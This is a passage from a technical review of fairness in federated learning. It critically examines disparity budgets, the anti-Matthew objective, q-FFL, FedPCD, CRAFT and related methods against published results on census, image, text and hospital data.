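Which level of fairness matters depends on how the model is used. In *Global Group Fairness in Federated Learning via Function Tracking*, Rychener, Kuhn and Hu (2025) suggest local fairness for companies that share a model for ranking job applicants, so that none of them discriminates, and global fairness for banks that share a credit model. For a model that rates photographs on phones, they suggest making the distribution of ratings similar on every phone. They call this client fairness, although it concerns predictions rather than their accuracy. None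 of these three kinds of fairness implies another.

### Errors that accuracy counts as equal

Accuracy counts every error equally, but a missed diagnosis and a false alarm harm a patient in different ways. Suppose two hospitals each have 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have a disease.

| | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Missed diagnoses | 80 | 10 |
| False alarms | 20 | 90 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
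| Share of sick patients found | 20% | 90% |
| Share of healthy patients with a false alarm | 2% | 10% |
| Share of all patients with a positive prediction | 4% | 18% |

If a missed diagnosis does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, the total harm is 1,620 units at Hospital 1 and 290 at Hospital 2. Both hospitals have 100 errors, but more of Hospital 1's are missed diagnoses, so Hospital 2 is better off whenever a missed diagnosis is the worse error. Hospital 1 is better off when a false alarm is worse, as it can be if the disease is mild and the treatment dangerous. A model that declared every patient healthy would also be 90% accurate.

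The same can happen inside one hospital. If the two columns were its women and its men, the accuracy gap between them would be zero, but the model would miss 80% of the sick women and 10% of the sick men. Yang, Payani and Naghizadeh (2024), in *Friends in Unexpected Places*, use three common measures of such gaps:

- Statistical parity compares the shares of people with a positive prediction. The gap here is 14 points.
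- Equality of opportunity compares the true positive rates, the shares of actual cases that the model finds. The gap is 70 points.
- Equalised odds takes the larger of the gaps in true positive rates and in false positive rates, the shares of healthy people with a false alarm. The gap is again 70 points.

Whether a training method appears to reduce inequality can depend on the measure. *Anti-Matthew FL* (Gao, Yao and Wei) splits census records between two clients, one with people who have doctorates and the other with everyone else. It measures bias by race within each client as the standard deviation across groups, which for two groups is half the gap. Replacing FedAvg with q-FFL reduced the standard deviation of accuracy across the two clients from 5.9 points to 4.0, and the average racial bias in accuracy from 4.9 to 3.9. But the average racial bias in the true positive rate, the share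 of high earners the model correctly identifies, rose from 3.3 points to 4.7.

### Adding a disparity budget for each client

One remedy is to keep the goal of protecting the worst-served client and limit the gap inside every client. Cui, Pan and colleagues, in *Addressing Algorithmic Disparity and Performance Inconsistency in Federated Learning*, minimise the largest client loss subject to

g_k(w) ≤ ε_k for every client k,

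where g_k is the gap between groups at client k and ε_k is the client's *disparity budget*. The gap may be in positive predictions or in true positive rates. Their main experiments use positive predictions.

A model that gives everyone the same prediction has no gap and meets any budget, so training can always start from one. Such a model is useless, and the loss term makes training improve on it. When the model meets the budgets, each step lowers a smooth version of the largest loss, which has the same exponential form as the tilted losses. When it exceeds a budget, each step reduces the excess gap without raising that loss. A second stage then lowers the average loss without raising any client's loss or breaking a budget.

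On census data, again with one client for people with doctorates and race as the protected trait, Cui and colleagues met both a 5-point and a 1-point budget. The tighter budget lowered accuracy from 73.1% to 71.2% for people with doctorates and from 82.0% to 79.6% for everyone else.

They also used intensive-care records from 11 hospitals to predict stays of more than a week. With the allowed gap set at 5 points, accuracy at the worst-served hospital was 61.6%, against 60.1% to 61.4% for the three other methods, but the gap exceeded that limit in at least one hospital. The paper gives the largest gap as 0.68, apparently a misprint for 0.068, or nearly 7 points.

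A budget on positive predictions does not guarantee equal quality, since a model could pick out the right tenth of one group and a random tenth of another. Also, if one group of patients really does stay longer in intensive care, a model must make extra errors to predict long stays equally often for both groups. A budget on true positive rates avoids these two problems but ignores false alarms.

### Narrowing gaps in both accuracy and bias

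Cui and colleagues cap the bias at each client, but one client's patients may still face much more bias than another's. Gao and colleagues argue that this gap can reinforce itself, because a hospital with few resources gets a less accurate and more biased model, which leads to worse decisions and worse future data. They call this the Matthew effect, after the idea that the rich get richer and the poor get poorer.

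Their objective, *anti-Matthew federated learning*, minimises all the clients' losses subject to three limits for every client k:

- f_k ≤ ε_b, where f_k is the bias between groups at the client;
- |F_k − the mean loss| ≤ ε_vl;
- |f_k − the mean bias| ≤ ε_vb.

Training has three stages. The first lowers the mean loss within the bias budget. The second narrows the differences between clients in loss and in bias without raising the mean loss. The third lowers the worst client's loss without raising any other client's.

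Gao and colleagues tested it on the intensive-care records, with race as the protected trait. They also tested it on public health insurance data, with sex as the protected trait and 51 clients, one per US state. In the table, bias is based on true positive rates, spread is the standard deviation across clients, and all figures are in percentage points.

| | Mean accuracy | Spread of accuracy | Mean bias | Spread of bias |
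|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals, FedAvg | 65.6 | 4.3 | 3.7 | 4.1 |
| Hospitals, Cui and colleagues | 65.5 | 2.7 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| Hospitals, anti-Matthew | 65.3 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| States, FedAvg | 70.2 | 8.2 | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| States, Cui and colleagues | 62.9 | 3.9 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| States, anti-Matthew | 62.4 | 3.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 |

For the hospitals, bias and unevenness fell with almost no loss of accuracy, but for the states, mean accuracy fell by 7.8 points. Gao and colleagues report a loss of at most 0.7%, but they compare their method only with others that also reduce bias, and on the state data those methods were already much less accurate than FedAvg.

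Their objective applies the bias budget to each client, but they count the budget as met when the mean bias across clients is within it. For the states, the budget was 1.5 points, and a mean of 1.5 with a spread of 1.3 means that some states were well above it.

The third limit can cause a new kind of levelling down. A hospital violates it when its bias is far below the mean as well as when it is far above, so training may make the model more biased at the fairer hospital. Limiting only bias above the mean would avoid this.

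### What these methods need to know about people

Both objectives require the value of a protected trait for every training record. A hospital may have recorded its patients' sex and race, but the developer of a phone keyboard has no reason to record its users' race. Asking for it would mean collecting sensitive data in a system meant to keep data private.

Even with the trait on record, a client may have too few cases to measure a gap. Suppose a hospital tests a model on 2,000 patients, of whom a tenth belong to a minority, and a tenth of those have the disease. The true positive rate for the minority is then measured on only 20 people. If the model finds 80% of cases, the measured rate will typically be off by about 9 points, so the hospital could not check whether the gap is within a 5-point limit. In their hospital experiment, Gao and colleagues kept only hospitals with at least 1,500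 records.

The methods also differ in what clients must send to the server. FedMinMax needs each client's loss on each group, and if a client holds only one patient from a group, that figure is the patient's own loss. But the server only uses totals across clients, so the cryptography that Ro and colleagues used for the Spanish keyboard could in principle hide the individual figures. Cui and colleagues' method and the anti-Matthew method compare individual clients' losses, gaps and gradients, which the same cryptography would hide from the server.

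Global fairness requires clients to share some information about their groups, because the gap over the whole federation depends on all the clients together. Rychener and colleagues proved that, in general, no penalty on this gap equals a weighted sum of the same penalty applied at each client. Their method pools the clients' predictions for each group into a common sample, which each client uses in its own training.

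Since predictions can reveal something about individuals, Rychener and colleagues also analyse a version with *differential privacy*, which adds enough random noise that the result hardly depends on any one person's record. The noise distorts figures for small groups the most. Miscounting correct predictions by five changes accuracy by half a percentage point for a group of 1,000 and by 25 percentage points for a group of 20.

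Yang and colleagues keep the trait on the client. The server trains several models, and in each round every client picks the one with the lowest value of

γ × (its loss) + (1 − γ) × (its gap between groups),

trains it and returns it. The server averages the versions of each model separately. The parameter γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much accuracy counts against fairness. On synthetic and census data with γ = 0, local fairness was comparable to that of methods with explicit fairness constraints or corrections. The server learns which model each client picked, but not the gap behind the choice. The method doesn't address global fairness, and a client with only a few people from a group may pick its model on the basis of chance.

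## What experiments with simulated clients show

Most of the evidence about fairness objectives comes from federations simulated on one computer. Researchers divide a public dataset among artificial clients, train a shared model with each of several methods, and compare the mean accuracy, the spread of accuracy across clients, and the accuracy of the worst-performing 10% of clients.

### The usual design

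The 2026 tests of FedPCD by Irshaid and colleagues follow this design on a fairly large scale:

1. They divide the images of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or Fashion-MNIST among 100 clients, with a skew parameter of 0.01, 0.1 or 1.
2. In each round, the server picks 5 or 10 clients at random. Each client goes through its training images once, and the server combines the results.
3. After 300 or 500 rounds, every client tests the final shared model on its own test images.
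4. They repeat all this with five random seeds, each with its own division of the data, and average the results.

For a given seed, every method gets the same division of the data, the same initial model and the same sequence of clients. A difference in spread between two methods therefore comes from the methods and their settings, not from these random choices. Researchers can't make this comparison in a real federation, because they can't repeat the same weeks of training with the same phones under each method.

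Small test sets still add noise. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so 100 clients sharing them equally would have 100 each. If a model's true accuracy were 73% on every client, its measured accuracy would vary across clients with a standard deviation of about 4.4 points by chance alone. At the mildest skew, with 10 clients per round, the standard deviation was 5.7 points for FedAvg and 4.7 for FedPCD, so chance could account for most of both.

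### The first results for q-FFL

Li and colleagues set the pattern for these experiments in 2019. They simulated the federation on a single machine, using four datasets. One was artificial, with 100 devices. The others came already divided, into 23 vehicle sensors, 1,101 Twitter accounts and 31 speaking roles from Shakespeare's plays, where the task was to predict the next character of text. All figures except the variance are percentages, averaged over five random splits into training and test data.

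| | Mean | Worst 10% | Best 10% | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data, FedAvg | 80.8 | 18.8 | 100.0 | 724 |
| Artificial data, q = 1 | 79.0 | 31.1 | 100.0 | 472 |
| Vehicle, FedAvg | 87.3 | 43.0 | 95.7 | 291 |
| Vehicle, q = 5 | 87.7 | 69.9 | 94.0 | 48 |
| Tweets, FedAvg | 65.1 | 15.9 | 100.0 | 697 |
| Tweets, q = 1 | 66.5 | 23.0 | 100.0 | 509 |
| Shakespeare, FedAvg | 51.1 | 39.7 | 72.9 | 82 |
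| Shakespeare, q = 0.001 | 52.1 | 42.1 | 69.0 | 54 |

The variance fell by 45% on average across the four datasets. It fell by 84% on Vehicle and by an average of 32% on the other three.

Vehicle is also the most convincing case. Each sensor had about 190 test examples, so chance adds only about 6 to the variance in accuracy across sensors. The worst tenth of sensors gained 27 points of accuracy while the best tenth lost less than 2, and mean accuracy did not fall.

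On the artificial data, mean accuracy fell by 1.8 points. Li and colleagues had applied their 1% limit on changes in the mean to separate validation data, and the limit did not hold on the test data.

The results on the tweet dataset are harder to interpret, because chance alone may produce a variance of about 450. If so, q-FFL removed most of the variance that any method could have removed. But FedAvg's variance on this dataset had a standard deviation of 132 across the five splits, so the size of q-FFL's effect is uncertain.

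The Shakespeare result probably has little to do with fairness. At q = 0.001 the clients' weights are almost the same as in FedAvg, yet mean accuracy on the training data fell from 72.7% to 66.7%. The drop is more likely due to chance or to the step size, which also depends on q, than to the tiny change in weights.

Li and colleagues also tested q = 1 on artificial devices. When all the devices drew their data from the same source, the variance was about the same as FedAvg's (88 against 85). When the devices differed, q = 1 cut the variance by 20% to 22% and lowered the mean by less than half a point.

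### What happens as q grows

Li and colleagues also report results for a range of values of q on the artificial data. The last column is Jain's index, calculated from an equivalent measure that they give.

| q | Mean | Worst 10% | Best 10% | Variance | Jain's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.8 | 18.8 | 100.0 | 724 | 0.889 |
| 0.1 | 81.1 | 22.1 | 100.0 | 666 | 0.900 |
| 1 | 79.0 | 31.1 | 100.0 | 472 | 0.924 |
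| 2 | 74.7 | 32.2 | 99.9 | 410 | 0.928 |
| 5 | 67.2 | 30.0 | 94.3 | 369 | 0.921 |

Up to q = 1, the worst-served devices gain a good deal and the others lose little. From q = 1 to q = 5, the variance falls by another fifth, but mean accuracy drops by almost 12 points, the best tenth of devices loses about 6 and the worst tenth loses 1. This is levelling down, although it is an improvement when measured by variance. Jain's index, which does not rise just because a model is worse everywhere, peaks at q = 2.

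One variant avoids part of the loss in accuracy. Li and colleagues trained eight models with different values of q and let each device keep the one that did best on its validation data. On Vehicle, the worst tenth of sensors had 70.0% accuracy, as with q = 5, and the best tenth had 95.8%, as with FedAvg. On Shakespeare, the variance in accuracy across devices was 72, higher than with q = 0.001 alone. The variant also multiplies the computation and communication in each round by the number of models.

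### Simpler rivals

Giving every client the same weight is a simpler way to protect small clients. It cut the variance from 724 to 525 on the artificial data and from 697 to 560 on the tweets, roughly three quarters of q-FFL's reduction in each case. On the artificial data it also kept the mean 3 points higher than q-FFL did, with nearly the same accuracy for the worst tenth of clients. On Vehicle it achieved only a tenth of q-FFL's reduction. The sensors there held similar amounts of data, so equal weights were close to FedAvg's, and the badly served sensors needed extra weight for a reason other than having little data.

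Michieli and Ozay, in *Are All Users Treated Fairly in Federated Learning Systems?*, compared the same two weightings on five datasets. With ten clients per round, equal weights raised accuracy from 70.6% to 78.9% on artificial data and changed it by less than one point on the other four. They treat equal weights as fair in themselves and report only the shared model's overall accuracy, so their results do not show whether accuracy became more even across clients.

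Li and colleagues compared q-FFL with agnostic federated learning, which minimises the largest client loss, on the two small datasets that Mohri and colleagues had used. One was part of Fashion-MNIST, split among three clients that each held one type of garment.

| | Mean | Shirts | Pullovers | T-shirts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 78.8 | 66.0 | 84.5 | 85.9 |
| Agnostic | 77.8 | 71.4 | 81.0 | 82.1 |
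| q-FFL, q = 5 | 77.8 | 74.2 | 78.9 | 80.4 |
| q-FFL, q = 15 | 77.1 | 74.7 | 77.9 | 78.7 |

q-FFL did better on the worst client than the objective designed for that client. Since q-FFL approaches the agnostic objective as q grows, the likely reason is how well each algorithm solves its problem, and Li and colleagues found that the agnostic one needed more rounds. Its figure for shirts also varied by 4 points between runs.

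On the census data, where one of the two clients held the people with doctorates, that client's accuracy was 69.9% under FedAvg, 73.0% under the agnostic objective and 74.1% under q-FFL with q = 0.01. With q that small, a client with ten times the loss gets only 2% more weight, which can hardly explain a gain of 4 points over FedAvg. The gain may instead come from q-FedAvg counting the two clients almost equally. In q-FedAvg, a client's share of the data affects only how often the server picks it, and here both clients took part in every round.

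### The larger comparison of 2026

Irshaid and colleagues compared FedPCD, which corrects FedAvg's update only as far as the clients' updates require, with ten other methods in 18 settings. The next table shows the results for one setting, CIFAR-100 with a skew parameter of 0.1 and 10 clients per round. It uses τ = 0.02 for FedPCD, as the paper's charts do, and omits FedHEAL and FedPW because their results were close to FedAvg's.

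| | Mean | Standard deviation | Worst 10% | Jain's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 16.3 | 6.7 | 6.8 | 0.855 |
| Agnostic | 12.3 | 5.4 | 4.4 | 0.837 |
| q-FFL | 15.0 | 6.3 | 5.8 | 0.849 |
| Ditto | 16.3 | 6.7 | 6.9 | 0.854 |
| FedMGDA+ | 16.8 | 6.6 | 7.1 | 0.864 |
| FedLF | 20.3 | 6.2 | 10.5 | 0.915 |
| FedFV | 25.7 | 7.2 | 14.4 | 0.927 |
| CRAFT | 28.7 | 7.0 | 17.5 | 0.943 |
| FedPCD | 32.0 | 7.2 | 20.3 | 0.952 |

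The agnostic method is the fairest by standard deviation and FedPCD is among the least fair, but worst-10% accuracy and Jain's index reverse that order. In all six CIFAR-100 settings, the agnostic method had the smallest standard deviation, but its Jain's index was the lowest or second lowest of the ten rivals.

Measured accuracy on small test sets also varies less by chance when true accuracy is low. With 100 test images per client, the standard deviation due to chance is about 3.3 percentage points at a true accuracy of 12% and 4.7 points at 32%.

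The agnostic method also often failed to raise accuracy for the worst-off clients, which is its purpose. On CIFAR-100, its worst-10% accuracy was below FedAvg's in all six settings. On CIFAR-10 with the strongest skew and five clients per round, it was 7.2% against FedAvg's 18.7%. On Fashion-MNIST, the easiest dataset, the method raised worst-10% accuracy from 30.5% to 44.7% at the strongest skew with ten clients per round. The poor results may reflect unfinished training more than the objective, because with five clients per round the server seldom samples the client with the highest loss. A benchmark scores an algorithm after a fixed number of rounds, so it cannot distinguish these two explanations.

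q-FFL barely differed from FedAvg. In 11 of the 12 settings on the two CIFAR datasets, its mean was within 1.3 points of FedAvg's. On CIFAR-10 its standard deviation was always slightly smaller, but its worst-10% accuracy was higher in three settings and lower in the other three. Nothing here resembles the result on Vehicle. Part of the reason may be the choice of q. Irshaid and colleagues tried 0.1, 1 and 10 and kept the best performer for each dataset, and if they judged performance by the mean, this would favour values close to FedAvg.

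Ditto's figures probably describe its shared model rather than its personal ones, because they equal FedAvg's on Fashion-MNIST and its mean was within 0.2 points of FedAvg's in all 12 CIFAR settings. At the strongest skew, almost all of a client's images belong to one class, so a personal model that fitted its client would score far above a shared one.

FedPCD had the highest mean accuracy in all 18 settings and the highest worst-10% accuracy in 17. Its biggest lead over FedAvg was on CIFAR-10 with the strongest skew and five clients per round, where its mean accuracy was 71.9% against FedAvg's 48.1%, and its worst-10% accuracy was 52.9% against 18.7%. Irshaid and colleagues report FedPCD at six values of τ in every setting but each rival at only one configuration per dataset, so picking FedPCD's best value afterwards biases the comparison in its favour. With τ fixed at 0.02, FedPCD had the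 highest worst-10% accuracy in 15 settings, and FedLF had the highest in the other three.

### Better training or fairer training

FedPCD reached FedAvg's final accuracy in 10% to 44% of the rounds. Much of its advantage is therefore speed, and a method that trains faster will look better on the worst clients' accuracy when the experiment stops.

Wang, Liu and Thuerey found the same pattern with CRAFT, which sets an exact amount of progress for each client's update. They used 1,000 clients, with 100 taking part in each round, a skew parameter of 0.1 and a 20-layer network. FedAvgM, which adds part of the server's earlier updates to each new one, is not designed to make accuracy fairer.

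| | CIFAR-10: mean | Worst 10% | Standard deviation | CIFAR-100: mean | Worst 10% | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 35.6 | 1.5 | 19.5 | 12.2 | 0.0 | 10.4 |
| FedAvgM | 46.3 | 4.0 | 24.1 | 21.3 | 0.8 | 13.0 |
| Agnostic | 29.4 | 0.0 | 21.7 | 6.7 | 0.0 | 7.9 |
| q-FedAvg | 35.2 | 1.9 | 19.1 | 12.6 | 0.0 | 10.8 |
| FedMGDA+ | 23.5 | 0.0 | 19.3 | 2.9 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| CRAFT | 80.6 | 47.9 | 15.9 | 39.8 | 13.7 | 15.4 |

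CRAFT has the highest mean accuracy on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but its spread across clients is the smallest on CIFAR-10 and the largest on CIFAR-100. FedMGDA+ has the smallest spread on CIFAR-100, but its accuracy is 2.9%, where guessing gives 1%. Wang, Liu and Thuerey describe the low spreads on CIFAR-100 as a sign of "uniformly poor" performance, and they treat spreads as comparable only when the means are similar.

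Kharaghani and colleagues build the same precondition into their definition of fairness, comparing the variance of two models only if the average loss of each is within a set tolerance of the lowest possible. This would exclude the agnostic models on CIFAR-100. However, nobody knows the lowest possible loss of a neural network, so in practice the reference is the best model anyone has trained. They report that in their own tests FairGrad, which penalises differences between the clients' gradients, consistently reduced the variance in client accuracy. Its mean accuracy was competitive with or better than that of existing fairness methods.

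CRAFT's spreads also contain a lot of noise. With 1,000 clients, each has 50 or 60 images on average and tests on about a fifth of them. At CRAFT's accuracy on CIFAR-10, test sets this small would by chance alone produce a standard deviation of about 12 points, compared with the 15.9 in the table.

With a smaller network and 100 clients, CRAFT's lead on CIFAR-10 shrank. Its mean accuracy was 72.2%, against 66.2% for FedAvgM, and the two had the same worst-10% accuracy, 49.1%. FedAvgM had the smaller spread, so a general improvement in training made accuracy as even across clients as a method designed to resolve conflicts between them.

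This smaller test has almost the same setup as one by Irshaid and colleagues, with 100 clients, 10 per round, a skew parameter of 0.1 and a small network. FedAvg's mean is similar in both, at 63.6% and 64.4%, but FedLF scored 60.3% in the tests of CRAFT and 75.3% in the tests of FedPCD. Wang, Liu and Thuerey had switched off FedLF's memory of clients absent from the current round to save storage, while Irshaid and colleagues had kept it. FedPCD also loses most of its advantage without such a memory. In these simulations, remembering absent clients seems to matter more than the exact rule for combining updates, and the ranking of methods depends on who ran the tests and how.

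### Pretrained language models

Naseer and Shoaib (2026), in *When More Parameters Hurt*, asked whether DistilBERT, a language model pretrained on large amounts of text, serves the worst client better than TextCNN, a small network trained from scratch. They trained DistilBERT with LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains small added matrices. They divided news articles in four topics (AG News) and tweets labelled positive or negative (Sentiment140) among ten clients. The gap is the mean accuracy across clients minus the accuracy of the worst client.

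| Dataset and skew parameter | TextCNN: mean | Worst client | Gap | DistilBERT: mean | Worst client | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, 0.1 | 86.6 | 54.5 | 32.2 | 80.8 | 30.7 | 50.1 |
| News, 0.5 | 95.6 | 91.9 | 3.7 | 93.6 | 92.3 | 1.3 |
| News, 1 | 94.9 | 89.3 | 5.6 | 93.1 | 93.1 | 0.0 |
| News, 5 | 97.8 | 94.7 | 3.1 | 91.3 | 91.3 | 0.0 |
| Tweets, 0.1 | 63.2 | 0.0 | 63.2 | 61.7 | 18.6 | 43.1 |
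| Tweets, 1 | 89.6 | 76.4 | 13.2 | 81.1 | 81.1 | 0.0 |

Naseer and Shoaib conclude that pretraining widens the gap between clients under extreme skew and closes it under mild skew. The news data fit this, but on the tweets pretraining narrowed the gap at extreme skew. Naseer and Shoaib suggest that DistilBERT's pretraining helped it with informal text, but they used only one seed, so the result could also be due to how the data happened to be split among clients. On the news data, one client had 118 articles and another had 34,742, and a different split would have produced a different worst client.

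The comparison has other weaknesses. TextCNN made five passes over the local data in each round, while DistilBERT made one and used a different training algorithm. DistilBERT's mean was lower in every row, which suggests that it had not finished learning. Its worst-client accuracy on the news data also swung between 15% and 32% from round 15 to round 50, so the gap of 50.1 points depends on when training stopped. The title's reference to parameters also fits poorly, because DistilBERT has 66 million parameters but the LoRA version trains only about 630,000, fewer than TextCNN's 2.7 million.

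The gaps of zero result from how the clients were scored. Naseer and Shoaib test each client on the common test set, limited to the classes in that client's training data, so two clients that hold the same classes get the same score from a shared model. If every client holds all four topics, the gap must be zero for any model, yet TextCNN shows a gap on the same division of the data. The two networks apparently were not scored the same way, which casts doubt on the comparison in every row. Even if the scores are right, the gap is misleading at a skew parameter of 5, where every client gets 91.3% with DistilBERT and the worst client gets 94.7% with TextCNN.

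They also tried to help small clients by weighting the LoRA parameters of client k, which has n_k examples, in proportion to (1/n_k)^β. They call β = 0.1 the aggressive setting and 0.5 the softer one, but the formula implies the reverse, since the smallest client gets 1.8 times the weight of the largest at β = 0.1 and 17 times at β = 0.5. They also state that the method approaches FedAvg as β goes to zero, but the formula approaches equal weights. After 20 rounds, the worst client's accuracy was 20.5% under FedAvg, 19.6% at β = 0.1 and 17.4% at β = 0.5. These differences are much smaller than the swings between rounds, so they do not show that reweighting fails.

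### What simulated clients leave out

The comparisons by Irshaid and colleagues and by Wang, Liu and Thuerey do not include clients that train alone, which matters when skew is extreme. With ten classes and a skew parameter of 0.01, two images from the same client share a class at least 92% of the time, whether each class gets the full parameter or a tenth of it. A client that always guessed its most common class would therefore be right at least 92% of the time on average, if its test images have the same mix. FedPCD's best mean with five clients per round was 71.9%. On CIFAR-100, always guessing the most common class would be right at least half the time, and the best mean was 18.3%. The shared model would still be useful to a client whose mix of classes changes later, but the benchmark does not test that.

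Dividing a dataset by label also produces unusually mild disagreement between clients. Every simulated client would accept the same label for the same picture, so a perfect classifier would be right for all of them, and better training can raise both the mean accuracy and the worst client's accuracy. FedPCD and CRAFT raised both on CIFAR-10. Clients who need different answers to the same input, such as people who would finish the same sentence differently, cannot all gain in this way, and these experiments include no such clients.

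A simulated client is also just a random set of photographs that does not represent a real person or institution. The clients in the worst-performing tenth change with each random seed, while in a real federation the same rural hospital or the same dialect may come last in every training run. FedPCD's gain of 34 points in worst-10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 is good evidence that the method changes how accuracy is distributed under this kind of skew, but not of how a hospital's patients would fare. Their outcomes depend on what the hospital could do without the shared model and which patients the errors affect.

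## Whether each client and its users gain: results on naturally divided data

Some datasets are already divided among real units, such as states, hospitals or the users of a website. In most studies that use them, the researchers hold all the data and simulate federated training on their own computers, but the differences between clients are real. The researchers can also train a model on each client's data alone and compare it with the federated model to measure how much that client gains from federating.

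### Twenty states and two kinds of bias

Corbucci, Heilmann and Cerrato (2025), in *Benefits of the Federation?*, asked when a client gains from joining a federation that aims at group fairness. Their clients were 20 of the 51 areas in a US census survey (the states and Puerto Rico), with at most 20,000 training records each. The tasks included predicting whether a person's income exceeds $50,000 and whether a person has a job. They measured accuracy and the gap in statistical parity, which they call demographic disparity.

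Ten of the clients had a large disparity by sex and the other ten had one by marital status. Some of this disparity was already in the data, but Corbucci and colleagues created or enlarged the rest by deleting records, so much of the bias is artificial even though the states are real.

Each state first trained two models alone, a plain one and one corrected for whichever disparity was larger there. The states then trained together with three methods, aimed at reducing disparity by either sex or marital status. FedMinMax protects the worst-served group, PUFFLE adds a penalty on disparity to each client's training, and reweighing weights each client's examples to offset the link between group and outcome.

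Compared with the plain local models on the income data, federation reduced the disparity by sex under all three methods in states where it was large, but very few states gained accuracy. Compared with the corrected local models, more states gained accuracy than reduced their disparity, and for most states, correcting the local model alone reduced disparity more than joining the federation did. Only a few states gained consistently. Vermont lowered its disparity by sex in all five of the federated settings that Corbucci and colleagues count, and West Virginia did so in four. Under FedMinMax, Utah, South Dakota and Wyoming improved on both fairness and accuracy.

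The corrected local model is the better baseline, because with an uncorrected one the federation gets credit for a correction the state could have made by itself. Corbucci and colleagues recommend that clients always make this comparison.

They plot the changes state by state but give few figures for how large the changes are. They describe the disparities as small and suggest counting a client as a winner only if it gains by some margin. One reason to require a margin is that small gains can arise by chance. If two models disagreed about a tenth of the people in a test set of 2,000 women and 2,000 men, chance alone would typically shift the difference between the two models' disparities by about one percentage point.

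The kind of disparity a federation targeted was a poor guide to which states would benefit. Corbucci and colleagues write that a state's own disparity often grew when the federation targeted the other kind. Yet under PUFFLE, states with a disparity by sex gained more from the federation targeting marital status, while the other ten, which had a disparity by marital status, gained more from the one targeting sex. Corbucci and colleagues suspect that the states' initial disparities explain this, but they did not test it.

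They also split the states into two federations by the kind of bias in their data. On the income data, this lowered both disparities in both groups but slightly reduced accuracy. On the employment data, it helped only the states with a disparity by sex, and accuracy rose slightly. To form such groups, clients would have to reveal which biases their data contain.

### Fairer models as a side effect of personalisation

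Yang and colleagues, in whose method each client chooses among several models based on loss and the gap between groups, also tested personalisation without a fairness term. They tried clustering, fine-tuning on each client's own data, and penalising distance from a shared model. On census and synthetic data, personalisation alone could narrow the gaps between groups within clients.

They offer two explanations. The first is that training with other clients exposes a client to more varied data, so a state with few records from one group can learn about that group from other states. The second is that when the more accurate model for a client is also the fairer one, any improvement in accuracy also reduces the gap. This second explanation does not always apply to statistical parity, which a perfectly accurate model can violate.

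The census test used all 50 states and Puerto Rico, but Yang and colleagues rescaled the features of six of them to make the clients differ more. In their comparison with methods built for local fairness, they report the gap averaged over clients, which does not show how many states' gaps widened. The baseline in that comparison is FedAvg, so it also does not show whether a state would have had a fairer model by training alone. On that question, they cite an earlier study of healthcare data in which Ditto gave better group fairness within clients than training alone.

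### Reddit users who did better alone

*Salvaging Federated Learning by Local Adaptation* (Yu, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) gave an early count of which clients gained and which lost. Its clients were 80,000 Reddit users who had each written between 150 and 500 posts in one month, and the model predicted the next word. This task stands in for phone keyboards, for which Google had trained a federated model on 7.5 billion sentences from 1.5 million people. Testing on the latest tenth of each user's posts came close to how someone would use such a model.

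Yu and colleagues compared the shared model with the model each user trained from scratch. They repeated the comparison with differential privacy and with robust aggregation, which replaces the average of the updates with their median to keep out malicious ones. The table shows the share of users whose own model was more accurate.

| | Plain averaging | Differential privacy | Robust aggregation |
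|---|---|---|---|
| Shared model as trained | 9.2% | 21.2% | 52.2% |
| Shared model adapted by each user | 0.04% | 1.9% | 18.7% |

Median aggregation discards unusual updates, and the users who send them most need the model to reflect their data. Most users would therefore have got a more accurate model by training alone than under robust aggregation.

Adaptation means that the user continues training the finished shared model on their own posts. Yu and colleagues tried four ways of doing this and apparently counted the best one for each user, which would make the results in the second row look too good. Even so, the change is very large, and a user can adapt the model without the server's help.

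The users who lost under plain averaging tended to write short, repetitive posts, such as the same two words over and over, which a small model of their own predicted very well. They were not badly served in the ordinary sense, but they could have done better alone. A measure of spread ignores that comparison, so it would not single them out.

Yu and colleagues then removed these 7,377 users and trained the shared model again. Mean accuracy stayed at 20.0%, and only 1.3% of the remaining users got a less accurate model. Dissatisfied clients can leave a very large federation with almost no loss of accuracy for the others, but each client's data matter much more in a federation of five hospitals.

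### More even scores between hospitals

Hospitals are the usual real-life example of clients that differ, because they use different scanners and treat different patients. Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *A New Perspective to Boost Performance Fairness for Medical Federated Learning*, proposed a method called Fed-LWR for this case. The idea is that a shared model will do worst at the hospital whose own model processes images most differently from it. After each round of local training:

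1. The server averages the hospitals' models, with equal weights, and sends the average back.
2. Each hospital runs its images through its own model and through the average, and compares the two layer by layer. The comparison gives each layer a similarity score between 0 and 1.
3. The server averages the hospitals' models again, this time separately for each layer, and weights each hospital in proportion to one minus its similarity.

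If three hospitals have similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 in some layer, their weights there are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. Unlike q-FFL, the method does not use the loss.

Yan and colleagues tested it on two tasks in which a model outlines part of an image: the prostate in MRI scans from six sources, and two structures at the back of the eye in photographs from four clinics. The score is the Dice coefficient, on a scale from 0 to 100. It is twice the overlap between the model's outline and the reference outline, divided by the total area of both. They published scores for every site, including its score when training alone, so readers can count the gains and losses.

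| | Prostate: sites that gained | Largest loss | Standard deviation | Eye: sites that gained | Largest loss | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | – | – | 3.5 | – | – | 7.3 |
| FedAvg | 3 of 6 | 4.8 | 4.5 | 1 of 4 | 1.9 | 7.8 |
| q-FedAvg | 3 of 6 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 2 of 4 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| Ditto | 3 of 6 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 2 of 4 | 0.6 | 5.6 |
| Fed-LWR | 5 of 6 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 3 of 4 | 1.6 | 5.1 |

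On both tasks, FedAvg made scores less equal across sites than when each site trained alone. On the eye images, q-FedAvg reduced the spread but produced the largest loss of any method in the table. It raised the worst-served clinic's score from 72.7 under FedAvg to 80.5, but lowered another's from 82.7 to 77.8. That second clinic scored 82.0 when it trained alone, so it would have done better not to take part, although q-FedAvg is fairer than FedAvg here by the usual measure.

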